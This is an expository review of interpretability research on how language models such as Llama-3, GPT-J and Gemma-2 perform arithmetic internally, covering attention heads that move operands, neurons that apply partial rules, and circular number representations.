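In off-by-one addition, the answer in each example is one too high, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", so a model that follows the examples should answer 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found that all six models they tested could learn this task from examples. To trace how Gemma-2 9B does it, they replaced activations with ones from a prompt that gave the normal answers to the same sums.

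Ye and colleagues propose the following sequence. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model computes a preliminary answer, 2. At the next token, 3, attention heads attend to the "=" and detect the mismatch. At the last "=" of the prompt, a second group of heads attends to the examples' answers, retrieves the mismatch and adds a "+1" to the preliminary answer for "3+3=". They call this second group function induction heads, because these heads work like induction heads but pass on a function instead of a token.

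With 16 examples, the model got 86% of the off-by-one problems right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the normal prompt, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

The heads' outputs also had the expected effect outside addition. In a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", the model should repeat the 3, but adding the outputs of nine heads made 4 more likely. No single head produced the whole "+1" effect, which came from the sum of their outputs. One head promoted the next number up, another suppressed the original number, and a third favoured all larger digits.

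The replacement test alone doesn't show that the ordinary sum comes first, because the replacement outputs came from a prompt that demonstrated ordinary addition. The heads' location is better evidence. In Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, the nine heads lie between layers 24 and 39. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, at the end of the network. With so few layers left, the model has little room to compute the sum after the "+1" arrives. Todd and colleagues' function vector heads in the same model all come before layer 20.

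Addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 is 43, two more than in base 10, suggests the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues propose that the model first adds in base 10 and then adjusts the result. It gave the unadjusted base-10 sum in 68% or 83% of the cases that needed an adjustment, depending on which digits had to change, and made an unnecessary change in 7% of the cases that needed none. The model seems to have learned to add 2 to a digit, but not reliably when to do so.

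In off-by-one addition, the model probably has one result before it has applied the complete rule. The operation can still come before the result in each step, with addition giving 6 and "+1" then giving 7. But a model doesn't have to assemble the complete rule before it starts calculating. Researchers could test this by looking for the intermediate result with a lens, as others did for problems with three operands. 6 should be the top prediction before the function induction heads act, and 7 afterwards.

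Adding a hidden k is different because the model has no complete sum to adjust and needs k before it can calculate anything. This may be why k appears in the middle layers and the extra "+1" appears so late.

### Uneven results across models

The early studies tested only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (*Steering off Course*, 2025) tried the methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks in vocabulary, factual knowledge and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with an inserted vector to its accuracy with five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

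| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The figures for the best settings are biased upward because the researchers tried many combinations and counted the highest score. In a 32-layer model, trying eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer gives 2,048 combinations. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations didn't reach half the accuracy that examples gave.

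In some cases, a few heads were also not enough to carry the task. For countries and capitals in Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Translation from English needed more heads than translation into English. Further training after pre-training tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse, which would be surprising if both methods extracted the same thing.

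A failed transfer is weak evidence that a model has no representation of the operation. The method may have picked the wrong heads, as it did in the add-k tasks, or the model may spread the information over several tokens. But the results make it risky to assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in another. Researchers have examined how only a few of the models in these studies do arithmetic.

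### One direction for all inputs, or one for each

A function vector is the same whatever the query. The difference between two operations inside a model might instead depend on the number they act on. In August 2026, Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested an intervention that allows for this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts described the operations in words. One case involved the integers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p:

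1. Ask for the number before 3 and, separately, for the number after 3. Subtract the second run's vector from the first's at the point where the answer begins.
2. Ask for the letter after "i", and add this difference at the same layer.
3. Check whether the model moves from "j", the letter after "i", towards "h", the letter before it.

Shan repeated this for each of the 16 numbers, always pairing a number with a letter at a different place in the sequence, so a copied answer would have produced the wrong letter. The score, like Cheng and colleagues' patching effect, was 0 for no change and 1 for a complete shift.

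The score averaged 0.55 across transfers in both directions between numbers and letters. Random vectors of the same length scored about 0.03. But a difference taken from the wrong pair of operations scored 0.29, so roughly half the effect was not specific to the intended operation.

This was the only one of 36 planned combinations to pass in both halves of the data. The model performed the tasks well enough to be tested in only 12 combinations in the first half and 6 in the second. At most 6 could therefore have passed in both, but the evidence is still limited to one success in one model.

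The successful transfer used layers 20 and 21 of 28, numbered from 0, and the source's answer began to transfer at layer 22. Cheng and colleagues also placed the start of calculation in this model at layer 22 or 23. The operation transferred before the answer partly because Shan's design only allowed layers before the answer began to transfer. But the effect at those layers could still have been weak, so the result supports an operation that is separate from the answer at that depth.

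Shan's experiment offers less support for the idea that the operation takes a different form for each input. Shan computed the difference at one place in the sequence and applied it at another, which can only work if the difference has something in common across inputs. The controls also did not include a fixed direction, such as the average difference over all 16 numbers. Adding that average to every letter prompt would show whether the input-specific part contributes anything.

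## How the operands reach the last token

A model that has identified the operation as addition still needs the two numbers before it can compute the answer. In "306 + 136 =", information about both numbers can come together only at "136" or at the final "=". Experiments on several models suggest that this usually happens at the last token, about halfway through the network. In one of these experiments, the first half of the network did not need to exchange any information about the particular operands between tokens. This is consistent with early task recognition, but it doesn't show whether the model has to identify the operation first.

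### The first causal map

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced the route of the operands through GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They paired questions that had the same operation but different operands, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They then copied the output of a single attention or MLP step, at a single token, from one run into the other. If r is the source question's answer, r′ the destination's, and p and p* the probabilities before and after the patch, then:

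effect = ½ × [(p*(r) − p(r)) / p(r) + (p(r′) − p*(r′)) / p*(r′)]

The effect is large if the patch makes the source's answer more likely and the destination's less likely.

Only a few places had a large effect: the first MLP at the operand tokens, attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention carries the operands and the operator to the last token, where the later MLPs produce the result.

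To check this, they used pairs with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying an output between such questions should still disturb the calculation if the output carries operands, but should change nothing if it carries only the result, 32. Attention affected the answer in much the same layers as before, most strongly at layer 13. The share of the total MLP effect that came from last-token MLPs in the second half of the network fell from 40.2% to 4.4%.

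Part of that fall may come from the formula. When the two answers are the same, it reduces to (p* − p)² / (2 p p*), which is barely affected by small changes. In another control, which avoids this problem, GPT-J had to answer questions such as how many apples Paul has if he has 5 pens and 8 apples. The answer is a number, but the model only has to find it in the prompt. Here the same MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect, so the need to output a number can't explain their large role in arithmetic.

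The map shows less about the order in which information arrives. When Stolfo and colleagues changed the operator and kept the operands, the patches had their effect at the same last-token layers. They also treated each attention step as a whole, so they couldn't tell whether different heads carried the operator and the operands.

### Heads that each copy one token

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual attention heads in Llama-3 8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Six of the model's 1,024 heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. They tested this by replacing the output of each of the remaining heads with its average over many arithmetic prompts. The correct answer's logit then scored 0.96 to 0.98 for the first three operations and 0.90 for multiplication, on a scale where the intact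 model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0.

Three heads were important for all four operations. Each attends from the last token to one earlier token. Counting layers from 0:

- a head in layer 2 attends to the operator
- a head in layer 15 attends to the second operand
- a head in layer 16 attends to the first operand.

The researchers also blocked attention from carrying any information into those three positions beforehand, and performance did not drop. So the activation at "68" doesn't need to contain anything about 226 or the minus sign before a head copies it. The swap at layer 14 of GPT-NeoX-20B had left this question open, because the copied activation could have contained a partly computed answer from the second operand's position.

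In this model, the sign seems to reach the last token long before the operands do. This supports the idea that information about the operation arrives first, at least when the prompt states the operation as a symbol. It doesn't show when the copied sign becomes an instruction that later layers can carry out. In word problems, which have no sign to copy, the operation reaches the last token of Llama-3 8B only at layers 13 and 14.

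Other studies also find that few heads matter and that their contribution ends around the middle of the network. The important heads in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) attend mostly to operands and operators. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) set the output of attention to zero at every token, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Accuracy on three-digit additions collapsed when the zeroing began at layer 16 or earlier, but hardly changed when it began at layer 17 or later. The operands that Baeumel and colleagues saw in NeoX with the logit lens appeared at about layer 21 of 44 on average, a similar relative depth.

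### Making the operands wait

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how long a model can put off this exchange and how few layers it needs for it. They split the network into three stages. For "42 + 20 =", the procedure is as follows:

1. Waiting. After the first few layers, replace each token's vector with its average over many prompts that have the same token in that place and the same operator, but random operands elsewhere. At "20", this is the average over prompts such as "7 + 20" and "63 + 20". At "=", it is the average over all the sums.
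2. Transfer. In the next few layers, let the last token attend to every token, but let the other tokens attend only to themselves.
3. Calculation. In the remaining layers, let the last token attend only to itself as well.

In the second and third stages, every token may also attend to the marker at the start of the text, because blocking attention to this marker is enough to ruin performance.

In symbols, the replacement for the vector at position t after the waiting layers is:

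x̃(t) = average of x(t) over prompts with the same token at t

The averages keep what the sums have in common, such as the format and the operator. At "20" they remove any information about 42, and at "=" they remove any information about either operand. The vectors at "42" and "20" each still encode their own operand.

The researchers developed the procedure on sums of the form A + B + C, with operands from 0 to 100. In Llama-3 8B, the waiting stage could cover the first 15 layers (0 to 14), but performance collapsed when it covered the first 16. With a 15-layer waiting stage, two layers of transfer (15 and 16) were enough. The researchers applied the same settings to other expressions and to the newer Llama-3.1 8B. In the table, faithfulness is the share of problems solved by the intact model that the restricted model also solves.

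| Expression | Llama-3 accuracy, intact | Llama-3 faithfulness | Llama-3.1 accuracy, intact | Llama-3.1 faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
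| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |

The lower faithfulness for A + B in Llama-3 8B is probably due more to the prompt than to addition itself, since faithfulness was 1.000 when the prompt was "The sum of 42 and 20 is".

The two transfer layers also matter in the intact model. Blocking the last token's attention to the earlier tokens in layer 15 alone greatly reduced performance on every expression, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two.

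Most heads in these layers are not needed. With 59 of the 64 removed, the otherwise intact Llama-3 8B still got 98.8% of the A + B + C problems right. Three of the five remaining heads attend to one operand each. Two of these are the operand heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found by a different method, and the other, in layer 15, attends to the third operand. For A + B − C, six heads were enough for 98.6% accuracy.

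GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B needed an earlier and longer transfer. The best settings were nine layers of waiting in both models, followed by eight layers of transfer in GPT-J and seven in Pythia. Faithfulness on addition was only 0.647 for GPT-J and 0.620 for Pythia. GPT-J's transfer stage, layers 9 to 16, overlaps with the layers where Stolfo and colleagues found that attention matters most.

### What the first 15 layers still know

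Mamidanna and colleagues describe the work of the waiting layers as "task-general", and give the example of recognizing that the prompt calls for three-operand arithmetic. Their results show that work common to all prompts of a task can come before any exchange of operands, but not that the model must identify the operation first.

Every average comes from prompts with the same operator, so the procedure hides the operands from the early layers but not the operation. The averaged vector at "=" resembles a function vector, which is also an average over many queries, and it may well encode "add". It may also encode only that a number comes next, in which case the last token could still get the operator from the vector at "+" during layers 15 and 16. The high faithfulness on subtraction shows that information about the minus sign reached the last token, but not whether it did so during the first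 15 layers.

The averages do supply something essential. The researchers tried four replacements for them:

- copying each token's original embedding
- averaging over prompts made of random tokens
- letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker
- running each token through the early layers in a prompt of its own.

Faithfulness was zero in all four cases, but each case removed the prompt's format along with the operation, so the failures can't show which of the two the model was missing. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that some replacements failed because they produced vectors unlike any the later layers normally receive.

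A more direct test would average over both additions and subtractions, so that until layer 15 the vector at "=" had the right format but no information about which operation to perform. If the model still solved both kinds of problem, that would mean it does not need this information before the operands arrive. If it produced plausible numbers but often added when it should have subtracted, that would mean the early layers normally supply the operation.

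The experiment also shows only that the exchange can be delayed, and the intact model may well start it earlier. Still, the restricted model seems to solve the problems in much the same way as the intact one. It relies on the same heads, and in both models the correct answer enters the logit lens's top three predictions at around layer 24.

### Failure on word problems and code

The procedure worked on several prompts that state the operation in words. Faithfulness in Llama-3 8B was 0.995 for "If you add 42 to 20, you will get" and 0.905 for the version with "subtract". But the procedure failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, even though the intact model got at least 99.4% of them right.

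| Prompt | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem about John and Jane's cookies | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python program that prints a + b or a − b | 0.001 | 0.020 |

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these prompts need additional components for understanding natural language or code. This explanation is plausible but not very specific, and it depends on which averages they used. In their appendix, they work through the averages for the symbolic prompts only and don't say whether they recomputed them for the others. If they had reused the symbolic ones, the failure would mean little, since unsuitable averages reduce faithfulness to zero anyway. But they probably recomputed them, because they couldn't have gotten an average for words like "add" from prompts such as "42 + 20 =", and the prompts containing those words worked.

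If so, the failure is unlikely to come from a missing operation. In the subtraction problem, John has some cookies and gives some of them to Jane. The prompts used to compute the averages all have this same story with different numbers, so the averages contain whatever the model normally computes from "gave" in the first 15 layers. Averaging removes whatever information about the particular numbers has moved to other tokens.

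In a Python program that sets a to 42 and b to 20 and then prints a + b, the second "a" may pick up the value 42 in an early layer, and the last token may later read it from there. The averages would erase 42 from that "a", and the attention restriction would prevent that token from retrieving it again. In the cookie problem, the number might move from "42" to "cookies". Letting only these tokens attend to the numbers during the first 15 layers would test this explanation.

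The second half of the calculation seems to be similar across formats. The operands also arrived at layers 15 and 16 in Cheng and colleagues' word problems, and symbolic, code and word problems use many of the same late MLP neurons. When Naganna and colleagues tested whether such neurons are sufficient, they left all attention heads and the MLPs before layer 16 unchanged, so their results don't rule out a different route for the operands in each format.

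### Expressions with two operations

To solve "42 + 20 + 15 =", a model could add 42 and 20 at an earlier token and pass 62 on to the last one. Mamidanna and colleagues' procedure prevents this by removing 42 from the vector at "20" and then stopping "20" and every later token except the last from attending to earlier tokens. Llama-3 8B still kept 99.5% of its correct answers on A + B + C and on A − B − C, so it doesn't need a partial result at an earlier token. Even the intact model solves only 29.6% of A − B + C problems, so its low faithfulness on them isn't good evidence of an exception. In Llama-3.1 8B, which solves nearly all of them, faithfulness was 0.967.

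Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Qwen2.5-14B by a different method. They copied a vector from an expression such as "3 + (6 − 2) =" into "0 + (0 − 0) =" and checked which number the model gave. The model gave the operands when the vectors came from the operand tokens, but it gave the intermediate and final results only when they came from the last token.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found the intermediate result in 63.6% of the problems that Llama 3.2-3B solved, which seems to conflict with this finding. For "(8 + 4) * 2 =", the lens showed 12 before the final answer. But these readings come from layers 16 to 27 of a 28-layer model, which is later than the relative depth at which Llama-3 8B transfers its operands. They don't state which token they read, but they show one list of predictions per layer, which suggests that it was the last token. If so, the two findings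 are compatible, because the restricted Llama-3 8B has 15 layers left after the transfer, in which its last token could compute first one result and then another.

The second finding does challenge a broader claim by Mamidanna and colleagues, who see their results as evidence that the model doesn't calculate step by step across layers. Csordás and colleagues argue similarly that models don't combine steps in arithmetic, because later steps don't use deeper layers. But the waiting experiment only rules out the need for a partial result at earlier tokens. Mamidanna and colleagues used the lens to look for the final answer, not for A + B, which might have appeared first.

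The expressions also differ. A model can add three numbers in any order, or perhaps all at once, whereas "2 + 3 * 3" can't be solved by working from left to right. Yet the need for an intermediate result doesn't predict well where one appears. Li and colleagues tested 32 types of expression with two operations and found three patterns at the last token:

- In nine types, including (a + b) + c and a + (b × c), the intermediate result became easier to recover and then faded as the final result took over.
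- In 16 types, such as (a − b) × c, it rose together with the final result.
- In seven types, including (a + b) × c, it hardly changed.

It is harder to show that the model uses the intermediate result. For (a − b) + (c − d), Li and colleagues disabled 16 heads that feed the MLP in layer 33, where the two differences mainly appear. Their success rate in recovering the final result fell from 81% to 27%, and their rates for the two differences fell from 47% to 35% and from 36% to 33%. They take this as evidence that the final result depends on the differences. But the most important of these heads bring in b and d, which the model needs for the final answer whether or not it computes the differences first. The small falls in the rates for the differences also seem unlikely to explain such a large fall in the rate for the final result.

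The 63.6% figure has its own weaknesses. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues counted a success whenever the intermediate result was the top prediction at any layer, and did not report how often an unrelated number of similar size would pass the same test. Because the operands ranged from 1 to 9, the intermediate result was sometimes one of the operands, as in 3 × 1. However, the intermediate result always became the top prediction after an MLP step rather than after attention, which fits calculation better than copying.

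They also trained a probe to predict from an operator's vector whether that operation comes first or second. It was 100% accurate after the first attention step. But the vector can't encode the order in general, because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. The text up to the multiplication sign is identical in "3\*4+5" and "3\*(4+5)", although multiplication comes first in one and second in the other. The probe could be perfect only if the test contained no such pairs, or if the tokeniser merged the sign and the bracket into one token. In general, the model has to determine the order of operations at a later token.

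Older models may fail at these problems even when the operands reach the last token. GPT-J solved fewer than 10% of Stolfo and colleagues' three-operand questions, much like NeoX. Training Pythia 2.8B on a small set of such questions raised its accuracy to about 40%. After training, the late MLPs at the last token accounted for 24.7% of the total MLP effect, up from 13.5%. This suggests that the model had failed at least partly because it couldn't combine the operands at the last token. Baeumel and colleagues, by contrast, attributed NeoX's failures to too little of the input reaching that token.

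## How the result is computed

Once the operation and both operands have reached the last token, the MLPs do most of the remaining computation. In Llama-3 8B, this begins around layer 16 (counting from 0), where Nikankin and colleagues could first read the answer accurately with a linear probe.

An MLP consists of neurons, about 14,000 per layer in this model. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the token's vector and adds a fixed vector of its own to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its response:

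MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here a₁ is the first neuron's response, or activation, and v₁ is the vector it adds. Applying the logit lens to v₁ shows which tokens that neuron makes more likely. To explain how the model gets from 226 − 68 to 158, researchers must find which neurons respond to the prompt and what each one adds.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on a given operation. They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds makes the number tokens in that range more likely. It is active for 226 − 68, but it doesn't distinguish the answer, 158, from other numbers in the range.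 Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or a property of one operand, such as whether the first number is even.

Many neurons produce the answer together, each raising the correct token's logit only slightly. In an invented example with just four active neurons, one promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, a third promotes even results, and a fourth promotes results from 140 to 165. Only 158 is promoted by all four. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it somewhere between memorising sums and following a general algorithm.

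The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. That figure may be too high, because the match only had to exceed 60%, and a long list of candidate rules gives every neuron many chances to match one. Switching neurons off provides better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. If several rules support each answer, much of the accuracy should survive this. Switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to a particular prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules.

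Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons together raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. The model seems to have enough rules for hard problems, but they work imperfectly.

Many of these neurons depend on the operation, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. A neuron can respond to subtractions whose results fall between 150 and 180 only if the minus sign and both operands already affect the vector it reads. At this stage, the model is therefore using the specific operation as well as predicting that the answer will be a number.

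*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to reproduce the choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. That is about as few units as researchers need when they use features trained specifically to be sparse. The experiment was a test of whether single neurons are a sensible unit of explanation, which some researchers doubt because a model may spread one concept over many neurons.

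### Numbers as points on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that a number's vector contains its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

With a period of 10, the circle is like a clock face with ten positions, and numbers with the same last digit share a position. Kantamneni and Tegmark used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line on which larger numbers lie further out. They call the combined shape a helix.

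On such a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. When the period is 10, the number 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, or a full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Researchers had earlier found this procedure, called the "Clock" algorithm, in very small transformers.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first operand and replaced that operand's vector with a reconstruction of the correct operand's vector. The reconstruction used nine values: the position on the line and two coordinates for each of the four circles. At the best layer, it raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the full vector. A reconstruction from nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method, without reference to circles, raised it by 6.1.

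In GPT-J's 28 layers, the MLPs from 14 to 18 mostly build the position of the sum from the positions of the operands. The MLPs from 19 to 27 mostly turn that position into logits for number tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which the operands combine. They suspect that the model uses the identity

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

which requires multiplying a property of one operand by a property of the other. The sum's helix also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

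The circles don't explain all arithmetic equally well. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix reconstruction raised the logit by 5.2, compared with 7.9 for the complete vector and 6.7 for the standard statistical method. The addition problems also used only numbers below 100. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100, so a sum such as 306 + 136 may not work the same way.

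### Rough size and last digit

A model can also find a sum by working out its approximate size and its last digit separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, does this for 36 + 59. One route combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. A parallel route uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The approximate total can be off by several units without changing the answer.

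Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the last-digit route even in text that contains no written sum. To predict the publication year of a journal volume, it can add the volume number to the year before the journal began. In one citation, the volume number ended in 6 and that year ended in 9. Replacing the internal feature for "6 plus 9" with that for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a similar division between circles with long periods, which approximate the size of the answer, and circles with short periods, which determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. The paper attributes the first job mainly to MLPs and the second mainly to attention. Nikankin and colleagues point out that it studied models with extra training on arithmetic, and in Llama-3.1-8B the MLPs do at least part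 of both jobs.

These accounts can all be true of the same model. A neuron that responds when the sum leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 5 follows a partial rule, and if the vector it adds points to position 4 on the circle with period 5, it also carries out part of the calculation on that circle. Neurons that respond most strongly to results in a certain range supply the rough size. Naganna and colleagues sorted the neurons that Llama-3 8B uses for addition into families of rules. For sums written in symbols, 808 neurons matched a digit pattern in the result, 596 a remainder and 387 a range, with some neurons in more than one family.

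The accounts differ mainly on how well the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe largely independent rules whose effects add up, whereas the Clock algorithm is a single procedure that should work for any two numbers on the circles. It is hard to tell from the models' errors which account is right. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did worse with larger operands, which could mean that the rules cover large numbers badly or that the positions on the circles are too imprecise.

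### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues asked whether models use the partial-rule neurons for arithmetic in general or only for prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ranked the important neurons in three Llama-3 models separately for symbolic problems, word problems and Python code. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they were longer. The models therefore seem to use a core set of neurons for all three formats, along with others that are more specific to one format.

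Researchers tested the common core by replacing the activations of all other late neurons with averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought performance close to that of the intact model, while keeping the same number of random neurons did much worse. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. When the researchers removed only the shared neurons, performance fell quickly as the number removed grew.

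They also looked for pairs of numbers that a model handled correctly in one format but not in another. For example, it might solve a word problem but fail on the same calculation in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

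Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in shared neurons, not from the use of different ones. The test is less conclusive than its success rate suggests, because both runs have the same operands and correct answer, and the copied neurons include those that raise the answer's logit. The patch may therefore just copy over a finished result. This shows that a symbolic prompt can use a result from a word problem, but the failed run might have gone wrong earlier, for example when the operands moved to the last token.

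The neurons don't always follow exactly the same rules in each format either. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3 8B matched the same rule families in all three formats, although the figure for addition was 53.9%. Partial agreement was more common, and the three sets of rule families had an average overlap of 0.64, where 1 means identical.

### Six months after August

Word problems and code state the problem differently from symbolic sums, but the answer is still a number. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also changed the kind of answer in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock.

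To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February, the second month of the following year. It does not move six places around a circle of the twelve months, although such a circle does exist in the vector at "August".

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study from the interpretability company behind it, shows how the addition works on separate circles. Each circle needs only the remainder after division by its period:

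| Period | August (8) | Six (6) | Sum on this circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves 4 |

All three results fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24. Circles with longer periods can distinguish these numbers. For instance, 14 has a different position from 4 and 24 on a circle with period 20. The short periods help because neighbouring numbers are close together on a circle with a long period. With a period of 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

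The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't move around a circle of months. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of questions when the sum was larger and the answer had to pass December. On a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing June. At the last token, a circular pattern for the output month became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition.

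### Before and after layer 18

To locate the addition, the researchers searched the last token's vector for a small set of directions that carry one part of the calculation. They searched separately for the starting month, the number to add and the result, using at most 16 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. They trained the search so that swapping only these directions between two prompts would have a predictable effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October.

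The table shows how often the best swaps had the expected effect at layer 18 on prompt pairs that the search had not used for training.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

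After the MLP at layer 18, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the result now worked. We would expect this if the MLP takes the two inputs and writes their sum. The evidence is weaker for plain addition, where swapping one operand worked less than two-thirds of the time even before the MLP. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has already partly merged the operands by then.

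Only a few neurons do most of this computation. The researchers selected those whose output vectors lie largely in the directions that carry the result of plain addition. They set the cut-off by eye and kept 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Using the same method, they selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain addition and from 81% to 37% on months questions with up to twelve months to add. When the researchers instead kept the 28 and set every other neuron in that layer's MLP to zero, accuracy was 86% for addition and 78% for months. Without the 28 neurons, the model still answered 51% of the hours questions within one cycle correctly (chance is 4%), so other neurons or layers must contribute. The additions that failed with only the 28 active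 mostly had two large operands, and the selection may have missed neurons with long periods.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with its own period, and the group's combined output points to the position of the sum. In the hours task, one part of a neuron with period 5 responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and another part responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as 6 and 11. Llama's neurons multiply the outputs of two such parts, so this neuron is strongly active only when both conditions hold. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that performs the multiplication their identity requires, and these neurons are a plausible candidate for it. For plain addition, however, the neurons don't separate the two inputs as neatly, and GPT-J's neurons don't multiply two outputs.

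### Moving a sum into another task

A search trained to produce an expected output may find directions the model doesn't normally use. Patching between tasks is a good safeguard against this, because Feucht and colleagues trained each search on only one task.

The researchers first copied the result of a sum into a question about months. If the source is "6 + 8 =", the model should answer February, whatever the original question was. Copying at layer 18 produced the expected answer about as often as the unpatched model answers comparable months questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% across months, weekdays and hours.

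In the other direction, they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model then gave the expected answer, 14 in this example, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. Every period in the model's set divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on all the circles. Answering a months question never requires the hundreds digit, which may be why the patch doesn't reliably supply it.

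Totals that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, still produced different numbers after patching. The copied activation must therefore have contained the total before the model converted it into a month. The patch also never made the model more likely to answer with a month.

Patching also helps explain the mistakes. "Twenty months after October" requires the sum 20 + 10 = 30, which corresponds to June. When Feucht and colleagues took the activation from questions the model had answered wrongly and patched it into sums, they recovered the correct total in 63% of interventions. That is close to the overall success rate, so the model may add about as well when its final answer is wrong as when it is right. Some of the other 37% may be failures of the patch rather than the addition. In many cases, the model apparently calculated the correct sum but failed to convert it into the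 right answer. Feucht and colleagues don't explain how this conversion works. It doesn't seem to be ordinary modular arithmetic, because the model does worse when asked directly for the remainder of a sum after division by 12.

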